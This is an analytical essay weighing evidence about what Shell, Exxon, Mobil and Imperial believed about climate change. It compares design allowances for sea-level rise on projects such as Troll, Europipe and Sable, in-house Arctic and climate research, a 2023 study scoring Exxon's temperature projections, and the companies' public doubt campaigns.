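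It is also unclear whether Shell ever built the extra height, because the platform it installed was very different from the one it was designing in 1989. According to Lindberg's *Troll on land*, a history for the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, Norske Shell's approved plan of 1986 put all the gas processing offshore, on a platform carrying 62,000 tonnes of equipment. In the spring of 1989, the Norwegian state company Statoil persuaded Shell to reconsider processing the gas on land. The partners agreed to onshore processing on 15 March 1990, and in May Norske Shell submitted a new plan that cut the equipment to 26,500 tonnes. Shell's 1989 announcement therefore concerned a design that the partners reconsidered that year and soon replaced.

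The published dimensions don't show whether Troll's deck was 30 or 32 metres above the sea. When Norske Shell ordered the concrete base in April 1991, Oil & Gas Journal's *Shell Orders Big Concrete Platform for Troll* (1991) gave the platform's total height as 1,410 feet, or 430 metres. Knott (1995), in *Offshore Northern Europe Last North Sea Giant Platforms Top Northwest Europe's Action*, gave the same figure after the installation and added that the foundations went 36 metres into the seabed. That leaves 394 metres above the seabed in a little over 300 metres of water, which puts the top of the structure some 90 metres above the sea, so the total must include equipment standing on the deck. Troll is therefore good evidence of what Shell intended in 1989, but not yet evidence that it paid for a higher deck.

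The reporters gave no cost for the additional height, but the contract for the base, worth 3.5 billion kroner ($552 million), allows a rough estimate. The base starts 36 metres under the seabed, passes through 300 metres of water and holds the deck 30 metres above the surface, so it is at least 366 metres tall and cost an average of about $1.5 million per metre. The last metre may have cost far more, since a taller platform gives the waves more leverage and is harder to keep stable under tow. Yet even at ten times the average, two metres would have cost $30 million, or 1% of the $3 billion Shell planned to spend, and a company with serious doubts about warming could have agreed to that.

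The allowance is oddly large if it was meant as a forecast of sea-level rise. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by about 6 centimetres a decade over the following century if emissions continued unchecked, with a range of 3 to 10. Shell and its partners were planning for a long-lived field. They had contracted to deliver gas for 29 years, and Lerøen reports in *Still going strong* that they had extracted less than half of the gas after almost 25 years of production. Over 50 years, the IPCC's central rate gives a rise of 30 centimetres and its highest rate gives 50, but Shell proposed an allowance of at least a metre.

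Shell's engineers did not have the IPCC's report in 1989, and some earlier estimates were much higher than the IPCC's. They may also have wanted room for bigger waves. Either way, they were planning for a bad case, which a firm can do without expecting that case to happen.

### Europipe, 1994

Europipe brings Norwegian gas to the German coast through the Wadden Sea, a fragile area of tidal flats. Designers of such a pipeline worry that storms and currents could strip away the sand on top and expose the pipe. *Morphology and Pipeline Design Through a Dynamic Landfall Area*, a paper on a later pipeline across the Black Sea, describes burial depth as a compromise, because a deeper trench makes the pipe safer but costs more and does more environmental damage. Burying Europipe deeper in the Wadden Sea to protect it would thus have had drawbacks for the German authorities as well as for the companies.

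In a 1994 document submitted to European authorities, the project's engineers noted that sea levels had risen over the previous century and that climate change might bring a "considerable increase of the frequency of storms". They called it a "most uncertain parameter" and concluded that the design should include protection against it. The Los Angeles Times, which reported the document, gave no figure for the depth or cost of this protection.

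Here the same engineers stressed uncertainty and recommended a precaution, which is consistent under the threshold rule. But this is awkward for the companies, because the engineers treated uncertainty as a reason to act early, while the public doubt campaign presented it as a reason to wait. The disagreement is about how to act on a doubtful forecast, and a person could take either side without hidden knowledge.

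Romke Bijker, a Dutch engineer who co-wrote the design specifications, gave the newspaper two reasons for including climate change. The designers had to consider the "most important aspects we have to include if we look 50 years ahead", and the companies wanted to convince the German authorities to let the project proceed.

Bijker's second reason greatly weakens the document as evidence of belief, since an applicant who doubted climate change would have included the passage too. The newspaper paraphrased him as saying "in part", so his professional reason still counts for something. He was also speaking about twenty years later, and his account went against the interest of anyone who wanted the document to look like a pure engineering judgement, which makes it more credible.

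The engineers may have put the risk at the high end for the same audience. Also in 1994, oil companies, insurers and governments formed the Waves and Storms of the North Atlantic Group to find out whether climate change was behind a run of bad weather. The group concluded that rising carbon dioxide would bring only "moderate increases" in surges along the North Sea coast and in wave heights. The Europipe engineers' "considerable increase" referred to the number of storms rather than the height of waves or surges, so the two statements aren't strictly comparable, but one would expect a research finding to sound milder than a premise chosen for safety.

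*The Europipe Landfall Project* (Grann, 1999) lists the pipeline's eight owners: Statoil, Norsk Hydro, Saga Petroleum, Esso (the name under which Exxon operated in Europe), Shell, Total, Elf and Conoco. Statoil was the operator and the largest investor, so the design document was not particularly Exxon's or Shell's. Exxon helped to pay for a pipeline designed with a changing climate in mind, but somebody would have to find its managers' comments on the design to show what they thought of that premise.

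### Sable, 1996

The Sable specifications describe their half-metre as "an estimated rise in water level, due to global warming". It is unclear who chose the figure. The Los Angeles Times attributes the sentence to Mobil's engineers but calls Bassem Eid the "author of the report". Eid worked for Maclaren Plansearch, a consultancy Mobil had hired to do the environmental assessment for the Canadian government. Mobil's engineers may have taken the figure from the consultants.

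Eid told the reporters that storms, huge waves and the rising sea were "all part of the discussion", and he wrote in an email, "I used the engineering standards of the day". If that is right, the half-metre reflects what a competent consultant in Nova Scotia thought normal in the early 1990s. Mobil hired him and adopted the result, which suggests that its project managers didn't find the premise absurd, but doesn't show whether anyone at Mobil's headquarters ever discussed it.

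Federal and provincial authorities each required a public review of the Sable project before the companies could build it, according to the Government of Canada. Mobil, Shell Canada, Imperial and the smaller Nova Scotia Resources applied as a consortium in June 1996. The review panel held 56 days of hearings and received 1,270 exhibits. The newspaper doesn't report whether any exhibit contained the famous sentence, but Eid was writing for a process that the companies knew would be open to officials and opponents.

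According to the Joint Public Review Panel's report, the consortium publicly promised to follow international standards on extreme weather hazards such as the hundred-year wave, though it hadn't specified which standards. It also proposed that an independent certifying authority check the final design. The panel did not mention an allowance for the sea level when discussing these commitments, but it did mention climate change when discussing environmental monitoring. The consortium had agreed to follow the federal guidelines on monitoring the physical environment, except for a provision calling for regular profiles of the sea's temperature and conductivity. The panel observed that these profiles, along with storm records, would help identify the onset of climate change during the life of the project, and it recommended that the companies collect both.

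The panel published this in October 1997, shortly before Mobil told American newspaper readers that the science was too uncertain. A critic could fairly say that it is inconsistent for a company to complain of uncertainty while trying to avoid collecting data. But the panel recorded no motive for the exception, and the companies may just have wanted to save money on measurements that would have been more useful to oceanographers than to them.

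### Whether half a metre was a forecast

If Mobil's half-metre was a forecast, the company expected extraordinarily fast warming. The table compares that figure with projections of the time and with the long tide-gauge record from Halifax, Nova Scotia. The IPCC's second report, in 1995, projected a sea-level rise of 50 centimetres between 1990 and 2100, with a range of 15 to 95. The table spreads that rise evenly over the period, which overstates the rise in the early decades because the IPCC expected it to accelerate.

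| Basis | Rise over 25 years | Rise over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC 1990, central rate | 15 cm | 30 cm |
| IPCC 1990, highest rate | 25 cm | 50 cm |
| IPCC 1995, central estimate | 11 cm | 23 cm |
| IPCC 1995, highest estimate | 22 cm | 43 cm |
| Halifax, 20th-century trend | 9 cm | 18 cm |
| Sable allowance | 50 cm | not stated |

Over 25 years, the half-metre allowance is more than three times the central projection of 1990, more than four times that of 1995, and about double the highest projection in either report. The coast was already sinking, but the specifications attribute the half-metre to global warming alone, and even the highest 1990 rate plus the entire Halifax trend comes to only 34 centimetres.

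The sea-level rise measured since then has also been much lower than the allowance. Satellites recorded an average global rise of roughly 8 centimetres in the 25 years from 1993. The South Shore Breaker reported an estimate that land in Nova Scotia is sinking by about 15 centimetres a century, which would add about 4 centimetres over the same period. The total of 12 centimetres is about a quarter of the allowance. Exxon Mobil shut the last Sable field in 2018. Even if the sea rises by a metre by 2100, the upper end of the Government of Nova Scotia's (2022) projection, the first half-metre would come decades after the field closed.

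The Los Angeles Times ended its article by saying that the sea off Nova Scotia was rising, as Mobil's engineers had "originally forecast", and faster than the global average. The engineers were right that the sea would rise, but the comparison gives them too much credit, because part of the excess over the global average has nothing to do with warming. A government scientist explained to The Coast, a Halifax newspaper, that during the last ice age an ice sheet pressed down the middle of the continent and made the land at its edge bulge upwards. Nova Scotia was on the bulge and has been sinking back since the ice melted.

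A figure so far above the projections could have several explanations. Eid or Mobil's engineers may have deliberately chosen a generous margin, as designers often do when extra height is cheap and a mistake could be fatal. They may also have had a longer period in mind. The phrase "for the 25-year life" is the newspaper's wording, not part of the quotation, and the review panel noted that the companies meant the facilities to remain usable well beyond 25 years. The IPCC's highest 1990 rate would produce half a metre over 50 years. Or somebody may have put the IPCC's half-metre figure for 2100 into the specifications without scaling it down.

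I would need the original calculation to choose between these, but the figure isn't Mobil's central estimate for the life of the field under any of them.

The allowance is better evidence that the designers wanted to be safe if the pessimists were right than that they were forecasting the rise. The word "estimated" in the specifications does suggest a forecast, but a literal reading would mean that Mobil expected the sea to rise twice as fast as the IPCC's worst case, which nobody on either side of the dispute has suggested.

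### A bridge whose builders had no side to take

Eid's appeal to the standards of the day can be tested by checking whether engineers outside the oil industry did the same. While Mobil was planning Sable, other engineers were designing a bridge across the Northumberland Strait, from New Brunswick to Prince Edward Island. The bridge builders had no part in the public campaign to cast doubt on climate change. Regulators and contractors who worked on the bridge told the Los Angeles Times that they had discussed climate change as they drew up the plans.

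Government scientists in the region were also studying the subject. Shaw, Taylor and colleagues at the Geological Survey of Canada submitted a study of climate change and Canada's coasts in 1994. The final version was approved in January 1996, five months before the Sable consortium applied. Its foreword called climate change one of the most significant changes facing humanity, but stressed how much about it remained unknown.

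If engineers in Atlantic Canada routinely considered a higher sea, then Mobil's allowance mostly shows that its designers were competent and up to date. Leaving it out would have required some confidence that the sea would not rise. The comparison has limits, since the newspaper mentions the bridge only briefly and gives no figure for any added height. Discussing a risk also falls short of paying to reduce it. Still, the comparison supports Eid's account and lowers the likelihood ratio an observer should give the Sable specifications.

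### The Mackenzie Delta, early 2000s

The regulators' requirements were already clear when Imperial applied to develop gas in the Mackenzie Delta, on Canada's Arctic coast. The plan covered three fields and a 1,220-kilometre pipeline to Alberta, according to the Mackenzie Valley Environmental Impact Review Board's *Mackenzie Gas Project*. Imperial led the project and owned one field outright, Shell Canada owned another, and Conoco shared the third with Exxon Mobil's Canadian arm, according to *The Mackenzie Gas Project Environmental Impact Statement* (Kennedy, Green and colleagues, 2004).

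In August 2004 the authorities issued 70 pages of instructions for the environmental assessment of the Mackenzie gas project. Park (2004) reported in *Mackenzie gasline project not a slam-dunk, says Imperial* that the applicants had to describe how human-caused climate change, as distinct from natural variation, could affect the C$5 billion project over its 30-year life. The instructions mentioned storm surges, water levels, fire and permafrost. Imperial's spokesman, Hart Searle, said the questions as a whole were within the range the partners had expected. Imperial had studied the effects of climate change on Arctic operations years before.

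Imperial answered with a 28-page report. It acknowledged that "uncertainty exists" and that a changing climate could affect the north, but concluded that the changes were unlikely to have any meaningful effect on the project. At a public hearing, an Imperial engineer said that "the project generally accepts that climate warming is occurring" and that the design calculations generally included it. The Los Angeles Times presents these statements as conflicting, but they may be compatible, because a pipeline designed for warmer ground should be damaged less when the ground warms.

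The approval process gave Imperial a different incentive from the one Bijker described. The Europipe engineers could reassure officials by taking the risk seriously and adding protection. Imperial also had to show that it had considered the risk, but it had a strong incentive to conclude that little would go wrong. The report's mild conclusion therefore deserves as much caution as what the Europipe engineers wrote about storms, because both applicants were writing for the people who would decide whether to approve their projects.

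All of this was public. Imperial's written answers to the review panel appeared on the regulator's website, and Imperial Oil's *Response to JRP IR Round 5* (2007) lists the company's commitments and where in the hearing transcripts it made them. It is unknown what the climate measures would have cost, and the partners never had to pay for them because they never built the project.

The engineer's remark is therefore the most informative part of the Mackenzie record, though it is a statement rather than a purchase. The engineer may have meant only that the team accepted warming as a premise for its calculations. Even if the engineer meant that the team believed in it, an Exxon Mobil affiliate was acknowledging warming in public. The remark is therefore useful for judging what the parent company said elsewhere, but it can't prove a hidden belief.

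## In-house research on a warmer climate

Imperial's researchers estimated how warming might affect oil operations in the Arctic more than a decade before an Imperial engineer told the Mackenzie hearing that the project team accepted warming. Shell and Exxon employees also wrote forecasts of a warmer climate. These studies give the reasoning behind their estimates, which the design documents mostly leave out, so readers can see how confident the researchers were and what they doubted.

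### Drilling in a sea with less ice

Ken Croasdale, who led Imperial's team from 1986 to 1992, was an ice engineer, not a climate scientist. He specialised in designing offshore platforms and pipelines for icy waters, according to the biography in Croasdale (2016), a report for the Canadian Academy of Engineering.

His team first asked whether a warmer climate might make Arctic oil cheaper to find and produce. Imperial had been drilling in the Beaufort Sea since the early 1970s and had sunk two dozen exploratory wells by the early 1990s. Thick ice made the work expensive, and the company cut back when oil prices fell in the late 1980s. Exxon's own science gave the team a reason to study the region, because Brian Flannery, the company's climate adviser, and Marty Hoffert, a physicist at New York University, had found in their modelling that warming would be strongest near the poles.

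To estimate how a warmer climate would change drilling costs, researchers first have to project how much fossil fuel the world will burn and how much of the carbon dioxide will stay in the air. A general circulation model, a computer simulation of the atmosphere's temperatures and movements, then calculates the climate for that amount of carbon dioxide. Croasdale's team used two outside models, from the Canadian Climate Centre and NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, and data from a report by Environment Canada, the government's environmental agency. From these they estimated how long the Beaufort Sea would have open water each year, and then what drilling would cost. An error at any step would affect the cost estimate.

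The team assumed that carbon dioxide would double by about 2050. Croasdale told an engineering conference in 1991 that nobody disputed that fossil fuels were raising greenhouse gases or doubted that the doubling would come by mid-century. His claim about the cause was well supported, but he overstated the agreement about the date. Five years earlier, in a study for Shell, Jacobs and colleagues had reported estimates ranging from 2040 to 2080.

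The team assumed that doubling of carbon dioxide when it forecast an open-water season of three to five months instead of two, and with it a saving of 30% to 50% on exploratory drilling and construction. The Los Angeles Times called the season forecast "spot on", citing a scientist at the US National Snow and Ice Data Center who said that the Beaufort's season had lengthened significantly and that the season in the neighbouring Chukchi Sea had grown by 79 days since 1979. But the team's forecast was for about 2050. If the Beaufort's season had lengthened as much as the Chukchi's, it would have gained most of the predicted three extra months by 2015, with carbon dioxide still far short of double, and the team would have underestimated how quickly the ice would retreat.

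Croasdale was too optimistic about costs when he told his 1992 audience that warming "can only help lower exploration and development costs". The Beaufort Regional Environmental Assessment's *Assessment Report on the Potential Effects of Climate Change* (2013) supports his point about longer seasons and adds that ships would need less icebreaking. But it also lists harms, including faster-moving ice that threatens drilling platforms, larger waves that delay supply ships, and fewer chances to use ice roads and artificial ice islands near the shore. Croasdale himself had warned about waves and rising seas, so he knew warming would bring some costs.

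He advised Imperial to plan for the harmful outcomes but not to base investments on the scenarios, because he thought the science was still uncertain. The dangers on land included thawing ground that could buckle and slide under buildings and pipelines.

The fact that Imperial had not invested in a longer season is, by itself, very weak evidence of what the company believed. At a discount rate of 7%, a dollar saved in 2050 was worth about two cents in 1992, so even a company certain of the forecast had little reason to spend money on it then. Croasdale gave his reason, however, so we know that doubt about the science played a part.

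Since 2012, Exxon Mobil and Imperial have held the rights to more than a million acres in the Beaufort Sea, for which they and BP bid $1.7 billion. By 2015 they had not started drilling and had asked the Canadian government to extend the lease to 2028. Buying the rights and then waiting makes sense for a company that thinks the ice may well retreat, but also for one that expects higher oil prices.

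### Frozen ground at Norman Wells

On land, Imperial was most concerned about its riverside plant at Norman Wells in the Northwest Territories, the 540-mile pipeline running south to Alberta, and the gas development it was considering in the Mackenzie Delta. It hired Stephen Lonergan, a geographer at McMaster University, to study how climate change would affect them.

Lonergan compared several climate models, including NASA's. All of them projected a warmer and wetter region, and he wrote that the effects "cannot be ignored". He told the company to expect sizable repair costs for roads and pipelines, more flooding along the river, earlier break-up of the ice in spring and more severe summer storms. He thought variability would be the greatest difficulty, because extreme heat, drought or flood could come at any time and engineers would struggle to plan for it. In 2015 he recalled that his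 superiors were most struck by the finding that the temperature could rise above freezing on almost any day of the year, which he said "shocked a lot of people".

His report still disappointed Imperial's managers, who had wanted to know what to do. Lonergan remembered an engineer asking him simply to say what would happen to the permafrost at Norman Wells and to the pipelines. The engineer needed a figure to design with, but Lonergan had supplied a range of possible climates and a warning about extremes. This helps to explain how a design team can settle on one firm number, like the half-metre at Sable, when the research behind it is much less definite. It also suggests that the managers took the subject seriously enough to want usable advice, although it doesn't show how likely they thought the warming was.

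Derick Nixon, a geotechnical engineer on Croasdale's team, was already studying the question. He concluded from historical temperatures that Norman Wells could warm by about 0.2 degrees a year, or 5 degrees in 25 years, presumably in Fahrenheit, the scale the Los Angeles Times uses. The newspaper put the warming in the central part of the territories at 3.6 degrees over the previous century, so his rate looks high, as one might expect from an engineer checking whether a foundation would survive.

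In a 1991 conference paper, Nixon wrote that recently finished structures in the north included no allowance for a warmer climate. He thought they could settle significantly as a result. Imperial had not commissioned the work, which he did in his own time, but he said the company "was certainly aware" of it and of the possible effects on its buildings.

Nixon's remark is evidence that the whole Exxon group had not long been acting on the forecasts. Exxon's managers had heard about global warming in the late 1970s. If they had firmly believed the forecasts and passed them on, an affiliate building on permafrost in the following decade would probably have allowed for warming. Nixon was writing about northern structures in general, and Imperial's designers may never have considered the question. Either way, the people designing foundations in the north had apparently not been told what Exxon's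 headquarters knew.

Builders also had a technical reason to wait. Many northern buildings stand on piles, long posts set into frozen ground that sink very slowly under load, a process called creep. *Effect of Climatic Warming on Pile Creep in Permafrost* (1990) presents a simulation in which the ground deep along the pile barely warmed for the first 10 to 15 years, after which creep sped up somewhat. At a discount rate of 7%, spending $10 million on repairs in 15 years is equivalent to spending $3.6 million today. The owner could also measure the ground for years before deciding whether to strengthen the building. A company that expected warming could therefore have had sound reasons to leave out an allowance for it.

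Much of this research was public, and Imperial could hardly have hidden the subject from Canadian officials, who were paying for studies of it themselves. Croasdale and Nixon spoke at conferences. Esso Resources, Imperial's exploration arm, helped pay for a government study of climate change in the same region, as Cohen (1993) acknowledges in *Mackenzie Basin Impact Study*. The Canadian Climate Centre hired two consultancies to study how changes in Beaufort Sea ice would affect the petroleum industry, and published a summary by McGillivray (1993), in *Impacts of climatic change on the Beaufort sea-ice regime*.

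### Shell's confidential report

A working group of six people finished Shell's main study, *The Greenhouse Effect*, in April 1986 for the Shell Environmental Conservation Committee. Shell issued it as a confidential report in May 1988. About thirty years later, the online news outlet De Correspondent obtained it along with other Shell papers. A Shell spokesman declined to confirm or deny that the papers were authentic, according to Scientific American's *Shell Grappled with Climate Change 20 Years Ago, Documents Show*.

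Jacobs and colleagues wrote that there was "reasonable scientific agreement" that more greenhouse gases would warm the planet, but no consensus about how much and no good understanding of the specific effects. If emissions kept growing, they expected carbon dioxide to double by the third quarter of the 21st century. In the most sophisticated models, this would raise the average global temperature by 1.3 to 3.3°C. They added that other gases could multiply the warming by a factor of 1.5 to 3.5. (The summary prints a degree sign after this factor, which may be why Scientific American reported it as 1.5 to 3.5 degrees of warming.)

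They also included dissenting views. Sherwood Idso, an American researcher, had calculated that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause only 0.25°C of warming, and the group described the resulting dispute among modellers as fundamental. They reported that nobody had yet detected the warming and that many scientists expected to detect it around the end of the century.

The chapter on implications opens by saying that whether significant warming would happen, and when, was "still a matter of debate". It then assumes that warming would happen anyway and lists the possible effects. This is a clear case of acceptance, because warming is explicitly a premise adopted for one chapter. Quoting the list as Shell's forecast is misleading because it leaves out that assumption.

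The group expected rising seas to affect the energy industry's platforms, harbours, refineries and depots, but was uncertain how much. The cost of defending them would depend on local conditions, such as how much protection a site needed against extreme storms and floods, and on whether governments compensated the companies. For Shell's own installations, the group assumed a rise of less than a metre and saw "little need" to consider moving any of them, because the sea would rise so slowly over the period studied.

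The study is a weak explanation for Shell's proposal to raise the Troll platform by a metre or two. Jacobs and colleagues estimated that 3°C of warming would raise the sea by 60 to 70 centimetres, about half of it from melting land ice and the rest from warmer water expanding. They mentioned that the West Antarctic ice sheet might break up and add 5 or 6 metres, but they did not plan for it. If Troll's designers read the study, they chose an allowance larger than the rise Jacobs and colleagues had assumed for Shell's installations.

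Shell's report *The Greenhouse Effect* gives only a few sentences to the physical threat to the company's facilities. It says more about new laws, changing demand for fuels and the company's reputation. It calculates that the fossil fuels Shell marketed and used produced 4% of the world's carbon dioxide from combustion, and it points to possible new business in alternative fuels, forestry and seeds. Most of the concerns in the report would not be visible in how Shell built its platforms.

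The report's summary warned that by the time anyone could detect the warming, "it could be too late to take effective countermeasures", yet it also concluded that the likely time scale did not require "immediate remedial action". The report tried to reconcile the two statements by recommending that researchers spend less effort predicting the exact climate and more analysing energy and policy options, and that the industry help governments find suitable measures.

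That position is coherent if spending a few years on analysis does little harm. It is harder to defend if governments needed decades to change their energy supply. The authors had reason to suspect they did, since they thought a global cut in fossil fuel use very unlikely. Still, they believed the risk was serious enough to prepare policies for, and they did not claim to know how bad it would be. Their report is strong evidence that by 1986 people at Shell's headquarters had thought carefully about the subject and were worried about it.

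By 1994, other people at Shell were emphasising the doubts. A Shell paper from that year, not marked confidential, set out climate sceptics' arguments and urged policymakers to consider "the weakness in the scientific case", although it also stated that nobody could dismiss global warming as scientifically unsound. Carroll Muffett, the president of the Center for International Environmental Law, told Scientific American that such papers gave Shell talking points for negotiations. The change in emphasis is hard to attribute to the science, which had not weakened since 1986, but different authors writing for a different purpose could account for some of it.

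In a 1998 memo, Shell planners imagined a violent storm striking the US East Coast in 2010, after which environmental groups sued the government and fossil fuel companies. Planners write such scenarios to test a company's strategy against possible events, and need not think any one of them likely. Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012, and Scientific American wrote that the planners had come close to predicting it. The memo shows that Shell employees could imagine being sued over climate change, and how, but it gives no probability for such a lawsuit.

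### How accurate Exxon's projections were

Exxon's scientists made numerical forecasts of global temperature that later researchers could check. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) examined 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications by scientists at Exxon and, after the merger, Exxon Mobil. They found 16 temperature projections in seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five papers from 1985 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models for 12 of the projections, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from outside research.

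Supran and colleagues scored each projection by comparing its rate of warming with the observed rate. They fitted one straight line to the projection and another to the average of five historical temperature records, both running from the projection's year of publication to 2019 or to its final year, whichever came first. They counted the projection as consistent with what happened if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two rates included zero.

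A scientist can fail this test by misjudging how much fuel the world will burn, even with a perfect understanding of the climate. The researchers therefore also compared warming with forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, measured in watts per square metre. Where a document gave only concentrations of carbon dioxide, they calculated the forcing from the starting concentration C₁ and the later one C₂:

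forcing = 5.35 × ln(C₂/C₁)

They then scaled the warming to a doubling of carbon dioxide, which produces a forcing of 3.7:

implied warming for a doubling = 3.7 × temperature change / forcing

For example, if carbon dioxide rises from 340 to 410 parts per million, the forcing is about 1 watt per square metre. A scientist who projected half a degree of warming from that rise was implying that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause 1.85°C of warming, whatever year the rise took place.

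The proportion of accurate projections also depends on how one counts them. Some documents contain high, low and central projections from the same model, which the researchers counted both separately and together.

| Unit counted | Consistent by rate over time | Consistent by warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| 16 individual projections | 10 (63%) | 12 (75%) |
| 12 distinct data sets | 10 (83%) | 9 (75%) |

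This is where the study's headline figure of 63% to 83% comes from.

The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with the error of a forecast that the temperature would not change. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one that does worse than the no-change forecast scores below zero. If the world warmed by 0.20°C a decade and a scientist had projected 0.15°C, the error would be a quarter of the no-change error and the score about 75%. The company's own models averaged 72% for warming over time and 75% for warming per unit of forcing. Eighteen academic and government projections averaged 69% on both measures. On average, the company's scientists projected 0.20°C of warming a decade and the others projected 0.19°C.

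Exxon's scientists also correctly predicted when human-caused warming would stand out from natural variation. Their median estimate in 11 documents from 1979 to 1985 was the year 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC announced in 1995 that it had detected a human influence on the climate.

Of the 16 projections, 12 were produced in-house, and these are not fully independent because they came from about three pieces of work. Seven came from one model that Exxon scientists developed with academics in the mid-1980s, four from a second joint model, and one from forecasting by Exxon's corporate planning department. This overlap makes the average score less certain but doesn't make the individual forecasts less accurate.

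A projection with wide uncertainty bars also passes the consistency test more easily. Three of the 12 data sets had no such bars, and both failures on the rate over time were among them. One projection from 1982 narrowly failed although its skill score was 82%.

Supran and colleagues also argue that the company's scientists did not particularly emphasise uncertainty in reports to management. They put the uncertainty in the company's projections at 21%, compared with 16% for academic ones. But the 21% figure is the uncertainty of the average of all 16 company projections, and the individual projections would vary about four times as much. A manager reading one memo in 1982 did not have that average, which was calculated later. Even in 1989, LeVine gave Exxon's board a range whose top was three times its bottom. The comparison with academics is fair, since the researchers treated both groups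 alike, but 21% doesn't describe how uncertain the forecasts looked to someone at Exxon.

The stronger finding is that the company's scientists never suggested there would be no human-caused warming. It directly contradicts any later claim that the company's own research left that question open.

Accuracy also doesn't show how confident anyone was. A forecaster can give the right figure while thinking there is an even chance of being badly wrong, and nobody in 1982 could have known how the forecast would score in 2019. In 1977, James Black, an Exxon scientist, presented the science to the company's management committee, using outside work. That projection, the earliest, overestimated the warming and had the lowest skill scores of all, including −49% on warming per unit of forcing. The climate physicist Anna Cabré told Science Media Centre Spain that Exxon already knew in the 1970s that emissions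 from its business caused warming. Its managers had certainly heard so by then, but the most accurate forecasts came later.

Exxon Mobil objected to the conclusion more than to the scores. Its spokesman Todd Spitler told Scientific American that the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and that its research had led to nearly 150 papers, more than 50 of them peer-reviewed. This answers the charge that Exxon kept its science secret, but it supports the main charge, because if Exxon's scientists agreed with other scientists, its executives could not appeal to the company's own research when they dismissed climate models in public.

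Critics could also question the researchers' independence. Supran and Oreskes disclosed in the paper that they had given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell fossil fuel shares. The paper's funding note lists the Rockefeller Family Fund, which had also helped pay for the 2015 reporting. These ties matter more for the paper's language, including its accusation that the company worked to deny what it knew, than for the scores. A sceptic can repeat the calculations, because the researchers used a method that others had developed for academic models and the internal documents are in public archives. The paper wrongly calls Lee Raymond the chief executive of Mobil in 1997, when he was running Exxon.

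### Whether managers shared the estimates

All of these studies had readers inside the companies, but there is far less evidence of what the readers made of them.

| Research | Known audience | Recorded reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Black's briefing, 1977 | Exxon's management committee | None in the 2023 study |
| Exxon briefing on carbon dioxide, 1982 | Exxon management, widely | A manager reused a graph from it in 1984 |
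| Shell's study, 1986 | Shell Environmental Conservation Committee | Shell issued it as a report in 1988 |
| Croasdale's studies, 1986–1992 | Exxon's offices in Houston and New Jersey | Exxon Mobil declined to describe any |
| Lonergan's study | Imperial's managers and engineers | Shock at one finding, disappointment overall |

The decision to pay for research is poor evidence that managers were convinced, because information is most valuable to someone who is unsure. In the earlier example, a $200 million structure would prevent $300 million of damage from higher seas. A firm that puts the chance of higher seas at 60% would leave the structure out and lose $180 million on average. If it could find out for certain beforehand, it would build the structure only when necessary, at an average cost of $120 million, so it should be willing to spend up to $60 million on finding out. A firm that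 puts the chance at 99% should spend no more than $2 million, and one that puts it at 1% no more than $1 million. Companies also fund research to win influence with regulators or to keep up with competitors, so the spending can't show exactly how unsure they were.

The researchers' conclusions are much better evidence, at least of their own beliefs. On Hormio's account of group belief, a company believes what the experts it has assigned to a question conclude. By that standard, Exxon believed by the early 1980s that fossil fuels would warm the planet substantially. Its modellers are more relevant here than Croasdale because Exxon had asked them to study the climate itself, while he took outside models as given and worked out what they meant for drilling.

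If "Exxon's belief" means what its directors believed, these forecasts are not enough to establish it. Minutes in which managers discussed one of the forecasts and explained why they relied on it or set it aside would be better evidence than another accurate projection.

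## What the companies said and paid for in public

The companies' public statements are much easier to find than their managers' private reactions to the forecasts. Mobil and later Exxon Mobil bought newspaper space, Exxon's chief executive gave speeches, and oil companies paid for groups that spoke on their behalf. Many climate scientists would have agreed with the mildest of these statements, but others were misleading or false. It therefore makes sense to compare each statement with the engineering separately.

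### The Global Climate Coalition

Most of the coalition's founders came from the coal industry, according to the Los Angeles Times. In the early 1990s they asked the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's trade association, for money and support. William O'Keefe, then the institute's executive vice-president, recalled that the major oil companies had decided "something has to be done". He had joined the coalition's board by 1993 and later became its chairman. He also brought in the institute and several of its members, including Exxon, Mobil and Shell.

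The coalition's annual revenue peaked at about $1.5 million, shortly before the Kyoto conference, which was small for a group with such a reputation. It spent heavily on lobbying and publicity, and its members also lobbied and advertised separately. In one video, which it sent to hundreds of journalists, the White House and several oil-producing countries in the Middle East, the coalition suggested that extra carbon dioxide would help crops grow and could solve world hunger.

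In a 1995 mission statement that Greenpeace later obtained, the coalition addressed rising seas, the danger that the platform designers were allowing for. It wrote of "a great deal of speculation about a potential sea level rise" and claimed that most scientists questioned predictions of a "dangerous melting" of the ice caps in Greenland and Antarctica. It added that warmer air could bring more snow, which would make a rise from melting polar ice less likely.

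The point about snow had scientific support, since the IPCC also expected extra snowfall to add slightly to Antarctica's ice. But the IPCC projected that sea level would rise half a metre by 2100, mainly because water expands as it warms and because mountain glaciers were melting. The coalition discussed only the polar ice caps and left out both of these causes.

The coalition's own experts were more candid that year in a primer on climate science that Mobil helped write. Supran and Oreskes quote its conclusion that contrarians had no "convincing arguments against the conventional model" of warming caused by greenhouse gases. The primer is better evidence of what Mobil's specialists thought in the mid-1990s than the Sable specifications are, because the people who wrote it were assessing the science, not choosing a safe height for a deck.

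DaimlerChrysler and the electricity company Southern were also among the members that left after Shell did in 1998.

### Mobil's advertisements

Mobil also campaigned under its own name. It ran an "advertorial", an advertisement written like an editorial, on the opinion page of the New York Times every Thursday from 1972 to 2001. Supran and Oreskes put the price at about $31,000 each in 2016 dollars, or about $1.6 million a year. Only a few of the advertisements concerned the climate.

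Mobil ran an advertisement in 1993 titled "Apocalypse no", which dismissed the previous year's warnings about warming as "media hype" and quoted two well-known sceptics, Robert Balling and Fred Singer. It titled a 1995 advertisement "The sky is not falling". In 1996 it told readers that particles from burning fuel offset the warming from greenhouse gases, an argument the IPCC had rejected by 1995. In 1997 the New York Times carried nine advertisements that Supran and Oreskes classed as expressing doubt.

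One of these was the advertisement that called the science too uncertain to mandate action. In it, Mobil also made the stronger claim that nobody yet knew "what role man-made greenhouse gases might play in warming the planet". Many readers would have taken this to mean that there might be no human contribution at all, and Mobil's own specialists had helped to reject the arguments for that view two years earlier. A defender could say that Mobil meant the size of the human contribution, which scientists were still debating.

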